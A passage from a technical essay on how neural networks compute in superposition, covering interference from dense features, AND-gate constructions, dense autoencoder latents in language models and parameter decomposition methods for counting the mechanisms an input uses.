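Idle circuits also pick up this interference, and their weights send it back to the working ones. A false reading has the same effect on an idle circuit whether it comes from a working circuit or a dense feature. If each dense feature is as large as a circuit's whole signal, $k$ of them act like $k$ extra circuits that are always in use, and $z$ in the error formula becomes $z + k$. In the example with 20,000 circuits and five in use, adding 45 such features raises the typical error from 0.32 to 1, making the noise as large as the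 signal. Reserving 45 dimensions for these features instead would reduce the number of circuits by less than 1%.

So we expect a network to keep its large dense features from interfering with its other features. The toy network with five features and two dimensions did something like this when its features were dense.

Only the part of a feature that varies causes this interference. Suppose a feature is always near 10, and a neuron picks up 3% of it by accident. The neuron receives an unwanted 0.3 on every input, and a bias of $-0.3$ cancels it. If the feature varies between 9.5 and 10.5, the remaining error is at most 0.015 in either direction.

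A feature that is 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when the feature is on half the time, but only about 0.1 when it is on 99% or 1% of the time. Features that are on about half the time therefore cause the most interference, and one that is almost always on causes little, provided that a bias can absorb its usual value. A token's position in a text (a token is a word or a piece of a word) has no such usual value, so all of its interference remains.

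By this estimate, a network can tolerate dense features, but they still do some harm. How much depends on how many there are, how much they vary and whether they share directions with other features.

### Ten thousand gates that share one feature

A dense feature also affects the circuits that are supposed to read it. Consider 10,000 gates, each of which computes

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f + g - 1.5).$$

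All of the gates share the feature $f$, which is 1 on half of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each gate also has its own feature $g$, which is 1 with probability 0.001, independently of the others. A gate outputs 1 only when both of its features are on:

| $f$ | $g$ | Input to the ReLU | Output | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 49.95% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 49.95% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.05% |
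| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05% |

On average, five of the 10,000 gates fire, and these are the gates in use if "in use" means having an effect on the output. But all 10,000 receive a non-zero input whenever $f$ is on, so if "in use" means having a non-zero input, every gate is in use on at least half of inputs.

That average is a little misleading, because no gate fires when $f$ is off and about ten fire when it is on. Interference grows with the number of circuits in use at once, so the network must be able to tolerate the interference from about ten circuits when $f$ is on.

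The shared feature also makes the gates more vulnerable to noise. A disturbance must exceed 1.5 to make a gate fire by mistake when $f$ and $g$ are both off, but 0.5 is enough when $f$ is on. This lower threshold applies to nearly all of the gates at once.

Suppose the network packs the gates into fewer than 10,000 neurons, and the resulting noise in each gate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. When $f$ and $g$ are both off, a gate fires by mistake only if the noise exceeds 7.5 standard deviations, which practically never happens. When $f$ is on and $g$ is off, 2.5 standard deviations is enough, so about 62 gates fire by mistake alongside the ten that should. These false outputs average only about 0.13, but they add up to about 8, compared with a correct total of 10.

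Halving the noise to 0.1 nearly solves the problem, since false firings then occur on only about one in 350 inputs with $f$ on. But the mean-square error is proportional to the number of stored circuits, so halving the typical error means storing a quarter as many gates.

The network could instead give $g$ more weight. The gate $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f + 2g - 2.5)$ computes the same function, and with $f$ on it has a margin of 1.5 again. But if the noise comes in with the reading of $g$, doubling the weight also doubles the noise, so the margin grows by only half relative to the noise.

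Errors in $f$ itself are worse, because every gate receives them. If the network represents $f$ as 1.2 when it should be 1, the margin in every idle gate shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. With noise of 0.1, the expected number of false firings per input rises from 0.003 to about 13. The ten gates that should fire also output 1.4 each. A later layer that adds up their outputs gets a total 4 too high, whereas ten independent errors of the same size would typically add up to 1.3. The error formula for circuits assumed that errors point in unrelated directions, which is not true when gates share an input.

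It would therefore make sense for a network to represent $f$ much more accurately than any single $g$. Reserving a dimension for $f$ would help, and 10,000 gates would use that one dimension.

### Neurons that are on but block noise

The hand-built construction blocks noise by keeping most neurons at zero, but about 20% of GPT-2's neurons are active at a time. The pair of neurons mentioned in the first section can block noise while both are on. They receive the same input $x$, the second has a bias of $-1$, and the next layer subtracts the second output from the first:

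$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

At $x = 3$ the neurons output 3 and 2, and the difference is 1. If noise raises $x$ to 3.2, they output 3.2 and 2.2, and the difference is still 1. The noise changes both outputs equally, so the subtraction removes it. Noise only changes the difference when $x$ is between 0 and 1, where the first neuron is on and the second is off.

An idle circuit could therefore rest at $x = 3$ just as well as below zero, as long as a bias in the next layer removes the constant 1. If a fifth of a layer's pairs rested at $x = 3$ and the others stayed below zero, 20% of the neurons would be firing with no circuit in use. GPT-2's firing rate is thus compatible with few mechanisms being in use, though this doesn't show that GPT-2 works this way.

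The trick works only if the same noise reaches both neurons. If another circuit writes to only one of them, the subtraction doesn't remove its signal, so circuits have to share whole pairs. Each layer then has $D/2$ units instead of $D$, and the average-error formula allows only a quarter as many circuits of the same width. But $h$ levels off at both ends, which may suit some computations better than a plain ReLU. If a circuit needs only half as many pairs as it would need single neurons, its width $d$ also halves and the capacity is unchanged.

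### Dense directions in language models

Most of the evidence on dense features in real models comes from sparse autoencoders, which multiply each learned direction by a number called a latent. Latents can't be negative, and most are zero on any given token, but trained autoencoders usually contain some that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents might be features of the model or by-products of training the autoencoder.

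Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They trained an autoencoder on the activations at layer 25, near the end of the model, and took the subspace spanned by the dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as usual. The result was the same with about 16,000 and about 33,000 latents. Longer training didn't get rid of the dense latents.

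So dense latents depend on something in the activations. The ablation alone doesn't show that the model uses it, since an autoencoder might learn dense latents for any high-variance direction.

Many of the dense latents formed pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. Because a latent can't be negative, the autoencoder uses two of them to represent a direction along which activations vary both ways. A variable that is present on every token and equally often positive and negative would show up as two latents, each active about half the time. Counting latents can therefore overstate the number of dense directions by up to a factor of two.

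Sun and colleagues also found that some dense latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Inserting artificial line breaks didn't change the activity of the paragraph latents, so these latents seem to follow the structure of the text and not just its formatting. In early layers, some latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". At layer 25, others raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that begin with the same letter.

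Another group, about 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, lies largely in directions that have very little effect on the output of the model's final matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token. Removing one opposing pair of these latents made the model's predictions more certain, and most of this effect vanished when the researchers froze the rescaling step before the final matrix. The model therefore appears to use this direction to regulate its confidence. A large, dense signal in such a direction interferes little with the next-token scores, which fits the expectation that networks limit the interference from these signals.

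In the middle layers, the researchers found directions whose meaning seems to change from one text to the next. In a text about a casino, one latent in a pair of opposites was active on facts about the casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers pushed the activations along such directions while the model was writing, then asked another language model which of the two topics the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the second model was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Such a direction may work as a storage slot shared by many topics, which would make it active most of the time even if each topic were rare. The researchers can't rule out that it instead represents a general property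 that is hard to describe.

By a rough estimate from the reported figures, the dense features at layer 25 would take up less than 5% of the activation space, even with a separate dimension for each latent. The 21 dense latents for initial letters made up 20% of the dense latents at that layer, which implies about 105 in total, and the model's activations there have 2,304 dimensions. The last two layers had more dense latents than the middle of the model, so the share elsewhere is probably smaller.

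Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Could they be artefacts of training?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a less favourable view of dense latents in 2025. They attributed these latents to the sparsity penalty, which in a common type of autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents active on each token. Averaged over the data, this penalty depends only on the latents' mean frequency. It is the same whether all latents are active on 1% of tokens, or a few are active on 50% and the rest are rare enough to keep the mean at 1%.

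The team added a second term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, and trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 9B. The dense latents largely disappeared, while the frequencies of the other latents hardly changed. Reconstruction got slightly worse for a given number of active latents. Automated interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent is active, stayed about the same or improved.

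This shows that an autoencoder can do without dense latents, but the model may still have dense features. For example, an autoencoder could split a token's position into twenty ranges and use a separate latent for each. If the ranges contain equal numbers of tokens, each latent would be active on only 5% of tokens, although every token has a position. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the team's write-up of the experiment, a reader raised a similar objection that the dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace, and that splitting them could improve the scores while moving the autoencoder further from the model's own features. A team member replied that this was "pretty plausible", and that they were sharing the penalty as an interesting idea but were not confident that it was a better method.

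The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. This suggests that the subspace reflects the network's structure more than the individual latents do.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how such a division can become arbitrary. In the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations. An autoencoder can rebuild this direction from one latent that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. If training limits only the number of active latents, both solutions are equally good, and different runs arrive at different combinations. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most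 damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding a small penalty on the size of the latents' values raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6% to 95%.

Delisle and Tan rank latents by importance, not by how often they are active, so their results bear on dense latents only indirectly. A direction with a huge variance also doesn't have to be dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced one such direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The problem was also mildest in the two Gemma 2 models, including the one that Sun and colleagues mainly studied. Still, a single dense latent may be an arbitrary slice of a dense subspace. This matters for interpreting the latent, but not much for the cost estimate, which depends on the subspace's number of dimensions.

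Some evidence also comes from transcoders. These are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they deal with computations more directly, by learning to reproduce what a model's multilayer perceptrons compute from their inputs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features in a transcoder with 30 million features and found plausible interpretations for six, including features for commas, line breaks and places where a sentence could end. The researchers were surprised that any interpretable dense features remained, because a transcoder that large has plenty of room to split them into rarer ones. They present these results as preliminary.

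Anthropic found no opposing pairs among these features. The two that seemed most opposed in meaning, one for likely ends of sentences and one for unlikely ends, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14, where exact opposites would have −1. Its researchers explain that opposing latents in an autoencoder represent two halves of one line, whereas opposing features in a transcoder would be computations that undo each other, which a model has no reason to contain. If a transcoder's features do correspond to steps in the model's computation, a dense feature may indicate a mechanism that is used on a large share of tokens. Such a mechanism would count towards $z$, unlike a dense variable that few mechanisms respond to at a time.

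## When features and mechanisms are not matched one to one

Researchers can usually count the active features in a real model, but not the mechanisms in use. The number of active features is a good guide to the number of mechanisms in use only if features and mechanisms match roughly one to one. Otherwise the two numbers can differ by a factor of hundreds, in either direction.

### An AND gate for every pair

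Hänni and colleagues study a task in which every feature feeds many gates. A layer receives $m$ features, each either 0 or 1, and has to compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$ is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. The obvious solution therefore uses one neuron per pair, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

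This construction needs far fewer neurons when $m$ is large. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires whenever at least two of them are on. A read-out finds the AND of features $i$ and $j$ by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both.

For example, take 10,000 neurons and put each feature in each subset with probability 0.05. A neuron then reads about 50 features and serves about 1,250 gates, and any two features have about 25 neurons in common. The average over those 25 neurons comes out roughly as follows:

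| Gate's own features that are on | Reading with 5 features on in total | Reading with 50 features on in total |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.15 | 3.4 |
| One | 0.2 | 2.45 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 1.6 |

With five features on, a threshold of 0.7 gives the right answer for nearly every gate, so 10,000 neurons can replace 499,500. The readings aren't exactly 1 and 0 because other active features sometimes fall into the same subsets. With fifty features on, this happens so often that a gate with neither of its features on gives a higher reading than a gate with both on did with five, and no single threshold works for both columns. Hänni and colleagues therefore assume that at most $s$ features are on, where $s$ stays fixed as $m$ grows. Their bound on the error grows as $s^2$ for gates with one feature on and as $s^3$ for gates with neither.

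Under that assumption, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of $\log m$. But the power in the proof is 8, and when $m$ is 1,000, $\log^8 m$ is about five million, which is ten times the number of gates. So the theorem only guarantees a saving when $m$ is much larger. (The example works with 10,000 neurons because it allows larger errors and an occasional wrong gate.) If the input features are in superposition, the number of neurons rises to about $\sqrt{m}$ in the paper's theorem and $m^{2/3}$ in its abstract, ignoring logarithmic factors.

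Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights represents all of these ANDs, in the sense that a suitable read-out exists for each. A researcher could therefore find a direction for an AND that the network never uses.

### Cleaning up between layers

The small false readings matter if a later layer uses many gates. In the example with five features on, the correct outputs add up to 10, but the readings add up to nearly 13,000, mostly from the 494,515 gates that have neither feature on. Giving each gate its own neuron to apply a threshold would remove the errors, but the network would again need 499,500 neurons.

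To build deep networks, Hänni and colleagues instead add layers that correct the errors while the features remain in superposition. Such a layer reads the approximate value of each feature and writes it, with random signs, to a random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ of its $d$ neurons. If there were no errors, every neuron would hold a whole number. It would hold 0 if no active feature wrote to it, 1 or −1 if one did, and 2, 0 or −2 if two did. The layer rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number, so a neuron at 1.2 returns to 1. It does this with pairs of ReLUs such as

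$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23),$$

which is 0 for $x$ below 1/3 and 1 for $x$ above 2/3. These are the same flat stretches that let a pair of neurons block noise while both are on.

The rounding fails if the errors arriving at a neuron add up to more than 1/3, or if three active features write to it with the same sign, since the rounding stops at 2. Storing more features increases the total error, and having more features active at once makes such collisions more likely. The method also depends on features being 0 or 1, so it can't correct errors in a feature such as an angle, whose true value needn't be a whole number.

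In a deep network, at most $s$ features may be on in each layer, including those that the network computes along the way. If each layer took the AND of every pair, five active features would become 10 in the next layer, then 45, then 990. The deep construction therefore allows only about $m$ gates per layer, so the circuit can combine only some of the pairs. Hänni and colleagues note that even then, features with very many partners would have unmanageable interference, so they split the gates into groups in which the partners are spread more evenly.

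### Bounds on the number of neurons

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how few neurons a network needs to compute $m'$ ANDs, each of a chosen pair of features, and output the results in a specified order.

The lower bound comes from counting tasks. If one architecture can perform any of $N$ tasks, depending on its parameters, then most of the tasks need at least about $\log_2 N$ bits of parameters. There are $m'!$ ways to order $m'$ outputs, so $N$ is at least $m'!$ and the network needs on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits of parameters. For 499,500 gates this is about 8.7 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square weight matrix would need about 1,050 rows and columns. In general, the number of neurons must be at least of order $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$, even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share of inputs, as long as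 that share is below one half.

For the all-pairs task, the bound depends entirely on the order of the outputs, because there is only one set of all pairs. Adler and Shavit also have a weaker bound for tasks in which the order doesn't matter, but it falls to zero when the task includes every pair. This helps to explain how Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than the ordered bound allows. They don't count the read-outs, which would contain the information about which output is which. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies trained networks on the same task, treats the read-outs as a stand-in for later layers that would use a large share of the pairs.

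Adler and Shavit prove the lower bound for inputs with just two active features. It therefore doesn't restrict how many gates can be in use at once, and neither does the earlier limit from the number of parameters.

They also construct a network that nearly meets the bound, using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. That is about 9,300 neurons for 499,500 gates, before constant factors. Unlike the random subsets above, this network is correct on every permitted input, because it resets its values to exactly 0 or 1 after each stage. The basic version permits only two active features. Allowing $v$ of them multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order $v\,2^v \log m$. With five active features, this factor is 160 even without the logarithm, which brings the total to about 1.5 million neurons, or three per gate. Guaranteeing correctness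 on every input therefore takes many neurons unless very few features are on.

### When one feature affects many gates

Adler and Shavit found that the best layout depends on how many gates read each feature. They define a feature's influence as the number of outputs it can affect. A feature can affect an output if switching the feature on or off changes that output for at least one setting of the other features. In the all-pairs task, every feature has an influence of 999.

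When influences are low, each gate can have its own random set of about $\log m'$ neurons, and both of its features write to that set. This works up to an influence of about $m'^{1/4}$, or 27 for 499,500 gates. A feature with that influence writes to about $m'^{1/4}\log m'$ neurons out of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$, so two such features coincide by accident on about

$$\frac{(m'^{1/4}\log m')^2}{\sqrt{m'}\log m'} = \log m'$$

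neurons. That is as many as a gate has in total. With higher influences, accidental overlaps would outnumber the intended ones.

Features with higher influence instead get one random set of neurons each, regardless of which gates read them, and a gate uses the neurons where its two features' sets overlap. This is much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, and it covers the whole all-pairs task. It works because there can't be many high-influence features. If each takes part in hundreds of gates, there are many more gates than features.

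The hardest gates combine a feature of low influence with a very influential one, meaning one that takes part in more than $\sqrt{m'}$ gates, which would be 707 here. If two very influential features are on together, so many neurons fire that many of these mixed gates would wrongly output 1. Adler and Shavit prevent this by adding a neuron that fires only when two such features are on and then pushes all the mixed gates' outputs below zero. A separate part of the network computes the AND of the two very influential features.

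With two active features, at most one gate in the whole task should fire, yet the network still needs a special mechanism to keep the noise down. The noise comes from the many idle gates that have received one of their two inputs. Adler and Shavit believe that most real features have low influence, in which case this problem would be rare, but they don't measure it.

### How many gates are in use?

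Suppose again that five of 1,000 features are on, and that each gate has its own neuron, with a bias of −1. The gates then fall into these groups:

| Gate's own features that are on | Number of gates | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 4,975 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 494,515 | −1 | 0 |

If a gate counts as in use whenever it has a non-zero input, 4,985 gates are in use, or about 1% of the total. If it must have a non-zero output, only 10 are. The causal definition gives at most 10, because removing a gate that outputs 0 changes nothing, and later layers may not use every non-zero output. By that definition, no gates would be in use in a network with random weights, where nothing uses the ANDs.

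Counting weight components gives yet another answer. In the network with 10,000 shared neurons, the matrix that reads the features has 1,000 columns, and each is a rank-one component that writes one feature to about 500 neurons. Five of these components are in use. The matrix doesn't contain separate weights for each of the 499,500 gates, which differ only in which neurons their read-outs average, so we shouldn't expect a method that splits this matrix into components to find the gates.

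So the count may be 5, 10 or 4,985, and anyone making a claim about sparsity should say what they are counting. For the noise in this layer, the relevant count is 5, because the false readings come from other active features that share neurons with the gate.

The 4,975 gates with one feature on also matter, even though they do nothing under the causal definition. *The Ball and the Box* considers gates that read their features from overlapping random directions, and groups the gates by how many of their features are on. With a threshold of 1.5 on the sum of two features, gates with one feature on have a margin of only 0.5, like the earlier idle gates when their shared dense feature was on. In the example, they also outnumber the gates that should fire by about 500 to 1, so the most likely error is that one of them fires by mistake. Raising the threshold increases their margin but reduces the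 margin of the ten gates that should fire. When the network stores far more features than are on, the best threshold reduces the width the layer needs by a factor of up to four.

These gates also tend to fail together. If the network reads an active feature as 1.6 instead of 1, and reads the inactive features as close to zero, then all 995 gates that combine the active feature with an inactive one are past the threshold. A rare misreading can therefore cause a huge number of errors, so an average error count can make a network look much less reliable than it usually is. In one simulated case with an extremely large number of stored features, all 4,096 sampled inputs were free of errors, yet the calculated average was $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ errors per input.

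### Few active features, many mechanisms

An AND gate needs both of its features, so five active features activate only ten gates. If one feature alone can activate a mechanism, the number of active mechanisms is quite different.

Take the earlier layer with 10,000 neurons and 20,000 circuits of width 10. Suppose that 100 features act as switches, each of which turns on its own 200 circuits, and that each switch is on for 5% of inputs. On a typical input five switches are on, so 1,000 circuits run. These features are sparse, and so is each individual circuit, since it runs on only 5% of inputs. But with $z = 1{,}000$, the error formula gives

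$$\sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1{,}000 \times 20{,}000 \times 10^2}{10{,}000^2}} \approx 4.5,$$

so the noise is more than four times as large as the signal. A thousand circuits in use is also the break-even point from before, so the layer would gain nothing from superposition.

The number of mechanisms each feature affects doesn't predict this outcome by itself. Each feature in the all-pairs task affects 999 gates and each switch affects only 200 circuits, but the switches bring a hundred times as many mechanisms into use.

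The 200 circuits behind a switch count as 200 mechanisms only if each also processes some information of its own. If they read only the switch, their combined contribution to the next layer would be the same every time the switch is on, and a single rank-one component could write it. A feature for French text, by contrast, might turn on many circuits for French grammar, each working on a different aspect of the sentence. But if most of these circuits also require a particular word, they behave like AND gates and few run at a time. The number of mechanisms a feature activates therefore depends on what else those mechanisms require.

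A long list of non-zero outputs can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose we replace every AND in the all-pairs task with an OR. With five features on, 4,985 outputs are now on instead of 10. But

$$x_i \text{ OR } x_j = x_i + x_j - (x_i \text{ AND } x_j),$$

and a read-out can supply the first two terms directly from the features. The only part that needs a ReLU is the same ten AND gates as before.

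One might also try to rescue the example with the switches by counting all 200 circuits behind a switch as one large mechanism. Then only five mechanisms are in use out of 100, but each has a width of 2,000. The error formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{5 \times 100 \times 2{,}000^2}{10{,}000^2}} \approx 4.5,$$

exactly as before. We can see why by writing the formula as $\sqrt{(zd)(Td)}/D$. It depends on the total width of the circuits in use, $zd$, and the total width of the circuits stored, $Td$. Regrouping the circuits changes neither, so it doesn't create any room.

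### One mechanism that reads many features

There can also be many more active features than mechanisms. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives the example of a layer of AND gates followed by a single OR over their outputs. If the AND gates covered every pair of features, the OR would be on whenever at least two features were on. A single neuron could compute this by adding up the features and subtracting 1. For 1,000 features, the logical circuit would have 499,501 gates, but a network could do the same computation with one mechanism.

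Suppose a detector adds up 500 features and fires if more than 275 of them are on. If each feature is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others, then about 250 are on for a typical input, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the detector fires on roughly 1% of inputs. Measuring the work done by the number of active features would give about 250 on every input. But the detector is a single rank-one component, and removing it would change nothing on 99% of inputs.

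If other mechanisms read the features individually, the layer might still need to reserve 500 dimensions for them. By the estimate in the previous section, this would reduce the number of circuits that fit into 10,000 neurons by about 10%. If only the detector reads them, an earlier layer can compute the sum and pass on just that, in one dimension.

A mechanism with many inputs also picks up more noise than one with few. Suppose this time that the 500 features are sparse and have random directions in 10,000 dimensions, and that the detector should fire if any of them is on. The detector takes the dot product of the activations with the sum of the 500 directions, which has length about 22. An unrelated active feature adds about 0.22 of noise to the result, and five of them typically add about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would fire by mistake on about one input in six. For a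 gate with two inputs, the same five features would typically add only about 0.03.

The typical error of a single detector grows as the square root of its number of inputs, so the width must grow in proportion to that number to keep the error constant. A layer that computes the OR of every possible set of $r$ features needs more width, because in some of these sets the errors all have the same sign. *The Ball and the Box* shows that the width must then grow roughly as $r^2$. A mechanism with 500 inputs can reasonably be counted as one mechanism, but it may need more width than one with two inputs.

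### One mechanism or ten components

The detector has rank one, so counting mechanisms and counting weight components give the same result. The two counts differ for a circuit that rotates a vector within a ten-dimensional subspace. Someone describing the network's algorithm might well call the rotation a single step, but its matrix has rank 10, so splitting it into rank-one components produces at least ten.

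The number of components in use also depends on how we split the matrix. For example, a rotation by 90 degrees in two dimensions sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$. We can split it into one component that reads the first coordinate and another that reads the second, or into one that reads the direction $(1, 1)$ and another that reads $(1, -1)$. The input $(1, 1)$ uses both components of the first split but only one of the second, while $(1, 0)$ uses one component of the first and both of the second. If the inputs come at all angles, neither split is sparser, and both components are nearly always in use.

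We could therefore count a rotation in ten dimensions as one mechanism, as ten components or, on particular inputs, as something in between. Under the error formula, this ambiguity seems to matter little as long as we count $z$ and $T$ in the same units, because treating a circuit of width 10 as ten circuits of width 1 leaves $zd$ and $Td$ the same. For example, if the components of the small language model in the first section always worked in groups of five, an average position would use 41 of 1,994 mechanisms, which is still 2.1%.

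Whether we count mechanisms or rank-one components matters more when mechanisms vary in rank. An input that uses four rank-one mechanisms and one of rank 100 uses five mechanisms but 104 components. If the components carry signals of similar size, the number of components is a better guide to interference. The number of mechanisms is closer to what a person would want in an explanation, but to get it from the components, a method has to decide which components belong together.

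### Which combinations leave room for superposition

A network may use few or many mechanisms on an input, whether its features are sparse or dense. When it uses many, the constructions don't allow extra computations, however sparse the features are.

If 500 of the 1,000 features in the all-pairs task are on, 124,750 gates fire, so the task has dense features and many active mechanisms. Some evidence from complexity theory suggests that no clever layout would help here. Adler and Shavit report Ryan Williams's observation that if a single layer could compute ANDs of pairs with substantially fewer neurons than gates, and with no limit on the number of active features, it would refute a well-known conjecture. The conjecture concerns how quickly an algorithm can find two orthogonal vectors in a large collection.

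Dense features with few mechanisms are the most complicated combination. Suppose a network has 1,000 detectors like the one with the threshold of 275, each adding up a different set of 500 features. Only about ten of them fire on a typical input, but the detectors still need their own neurons. If ten detectors shared a neuron and one fired, the neuron would also receive the sums from the nine idle ones. A bias can cancel the average of those sums, but their total still varies by about 34 from input to input, whereas a detector that fires exceeds its threshold by only about 4. Once the thresholds have set the idle detectors to zero, later layers can share neurons among the circuits that the detectors switch on.

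| | Few mechanisms in use | Many mechanisms in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | AND of every pair, 5 of 1,000 features on: 10 of 499,500 gates fire. There is room. | 5 of 100 switches on, each starting 200 circuits: 1,000 of 20,000 circuits run. There is no room. |
| Dense features | 1,000 detectors, each adding up 500 features that are on half the time: about 10 fire. There is room after the thresholds, but not for the detectors themselves. | AND of every pair, 500 of 1,000 features on: 124,750 of 499,500 gates fire. There is no room. |

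## Finding the weight components that an input uses

Researchers have to find a trained network's mechanisms before they can count how many it uses, and there are infinitely many ways to split its weights into pieces. Parameter decomposition methods choose a split by training for sparsity. They look for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input.

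Interference is the reason to expect a network that computes in superposition to use only a few mechanisms at once. The methods for finding weight components assume that it does, and search for the split of the weights that comes closest to making this true.

### From a fixed number to a learned importance

Braun and colleagues published the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component was a full set of weights for the network. They trained the components to add up to the network's weights and to be simple, which in practice meant having low rank and spanning few layers. They wanted the shortest possible description of what the network does on each input.

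To decide which components an input needed, they estimated each component's effect on the output from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the weights. They then ran the network with only the $k$ components that had the largest estimated effects, and trained these to reproduce the original output. (They fixed $k$ as an average over a batch, so some inputs could use more components than others.)

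This took a lot of memory, since 1,000 components need as much as 1,000 copies of the network. Gradients can also be misleading. Suppose a component writes −5 to a neuron whose total input is −3. A tiny change to the component leaves the neuron below zero, so the gradient through that neuron is zero. But removing the component would raise the input to 2 and switch the neuron on.

The bigger problem for measuring sparsity is that researchers had to choose $k$ in advance. This seems to have caused an error in the decomposition of a toy network that approximates 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The attribution method split the matrix that reads out the neurons into 100 components, roughly one per function. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same kind of network without fixing $k$ and found 50 components in that matrix, many of which were needed for every function. They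 concluded that the matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50, and that the earlier result came from a badly chosen $k$.

Stochastic parameter decomposition uses rank-one components that each belong to a single weight matrix. It uses causal importance instead of gradients. Causal importance is a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that predicts how far one can ablate a component on a given input without changing the output. A component has to stay whole if $g$ is 1, and one can scale it down by any amount, even to zero, if $g$ is 0.

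For each component, a small auxiliary network learns to predict the importance $g$. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number between its $g$ and 1, then runs the network with the resulting weights. If the output changes, training adjusts the components and their predicted importances to reduce the change. A penalty also pushes the importances towards zero. Without it, the auxiliary networks could predict an importance of 1 for every component on every input, and the output would never change.

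### How the adversarial version works

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a third method, adversarial parameter decomposition, which they used to decompose the small language model described in the first section. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the rank-one components fail to capture. The method always treats $\Delta$ as unused and trains it to be small.

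A single auxiliary network predicts all the importances. It takes the language model's activations at every position in a text and outputs a value of $g$ for every component at every position. Going by its reported dimensions, the network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

The importances then set limits on the masks, which are the numbers that multiply the components:

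$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

For example, a component with an importance of 0.4 can have any mask from 0.4 to 1, and its mask is 0.7 when $r_c = 0.5$. The mask is always 1 when the importance is 1, and equals $r_c$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, when the importance is 0. At each position, the model runs with the weights $\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top$ plus a similarly scaled $\Delta$.

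Ideally, the output would stay approximately the same for every possible choice of the $r_c$. The method measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Nobody can check every choice, so training uses two samples. In the first, each $r_c$ is a random number. In the second, an adversary starts from some choice of the $r_c$ and uses gradients to adjust it step by step to make the divergence as large as possible.

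Random masks alone would miss rare but severe failures. Suppose the output breaks only if twenty particular unused components all have masks below 0.1. Random masks between 0 and 1 would produce this about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, whereas an adversary can search for such masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that if the decomposition was trained without an adversary, adversarially chosen masks could make the decomposed model's predictions worse than random guesses.

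The importance penalty, averaged over positions, is

$$\sum_c g_c^{\,p}.$$

The exponent $p$ starts at 2 and falls to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty at the start but about 0.4 at the end, while a component of full importance adds 1 throughout. By the end, the penalty is much closer to a count of the components with non-zero importance, so training can lower it substantially by pushing small values all the way to zero.

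### Penalising importance instead of activation

A component responds to an input whenever $v_c \cdot x$ is non-zero. In a network with superposition, penalising components for responding would favour the wrong ones.

Take the toy network that stores five sparse features in two dimensions. Its feature directions can form a regular pentagon, and a second weight matrix reads the two dimensions to recover the five features. The natural split of this matrix has five components, one per feature. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the five components read

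$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81.$$

All of the components respond to the input. But with a bias slightly below −0.31, the ReLU sets the last four outputs to zero whether or not their components are present, so only the first component is causally important.

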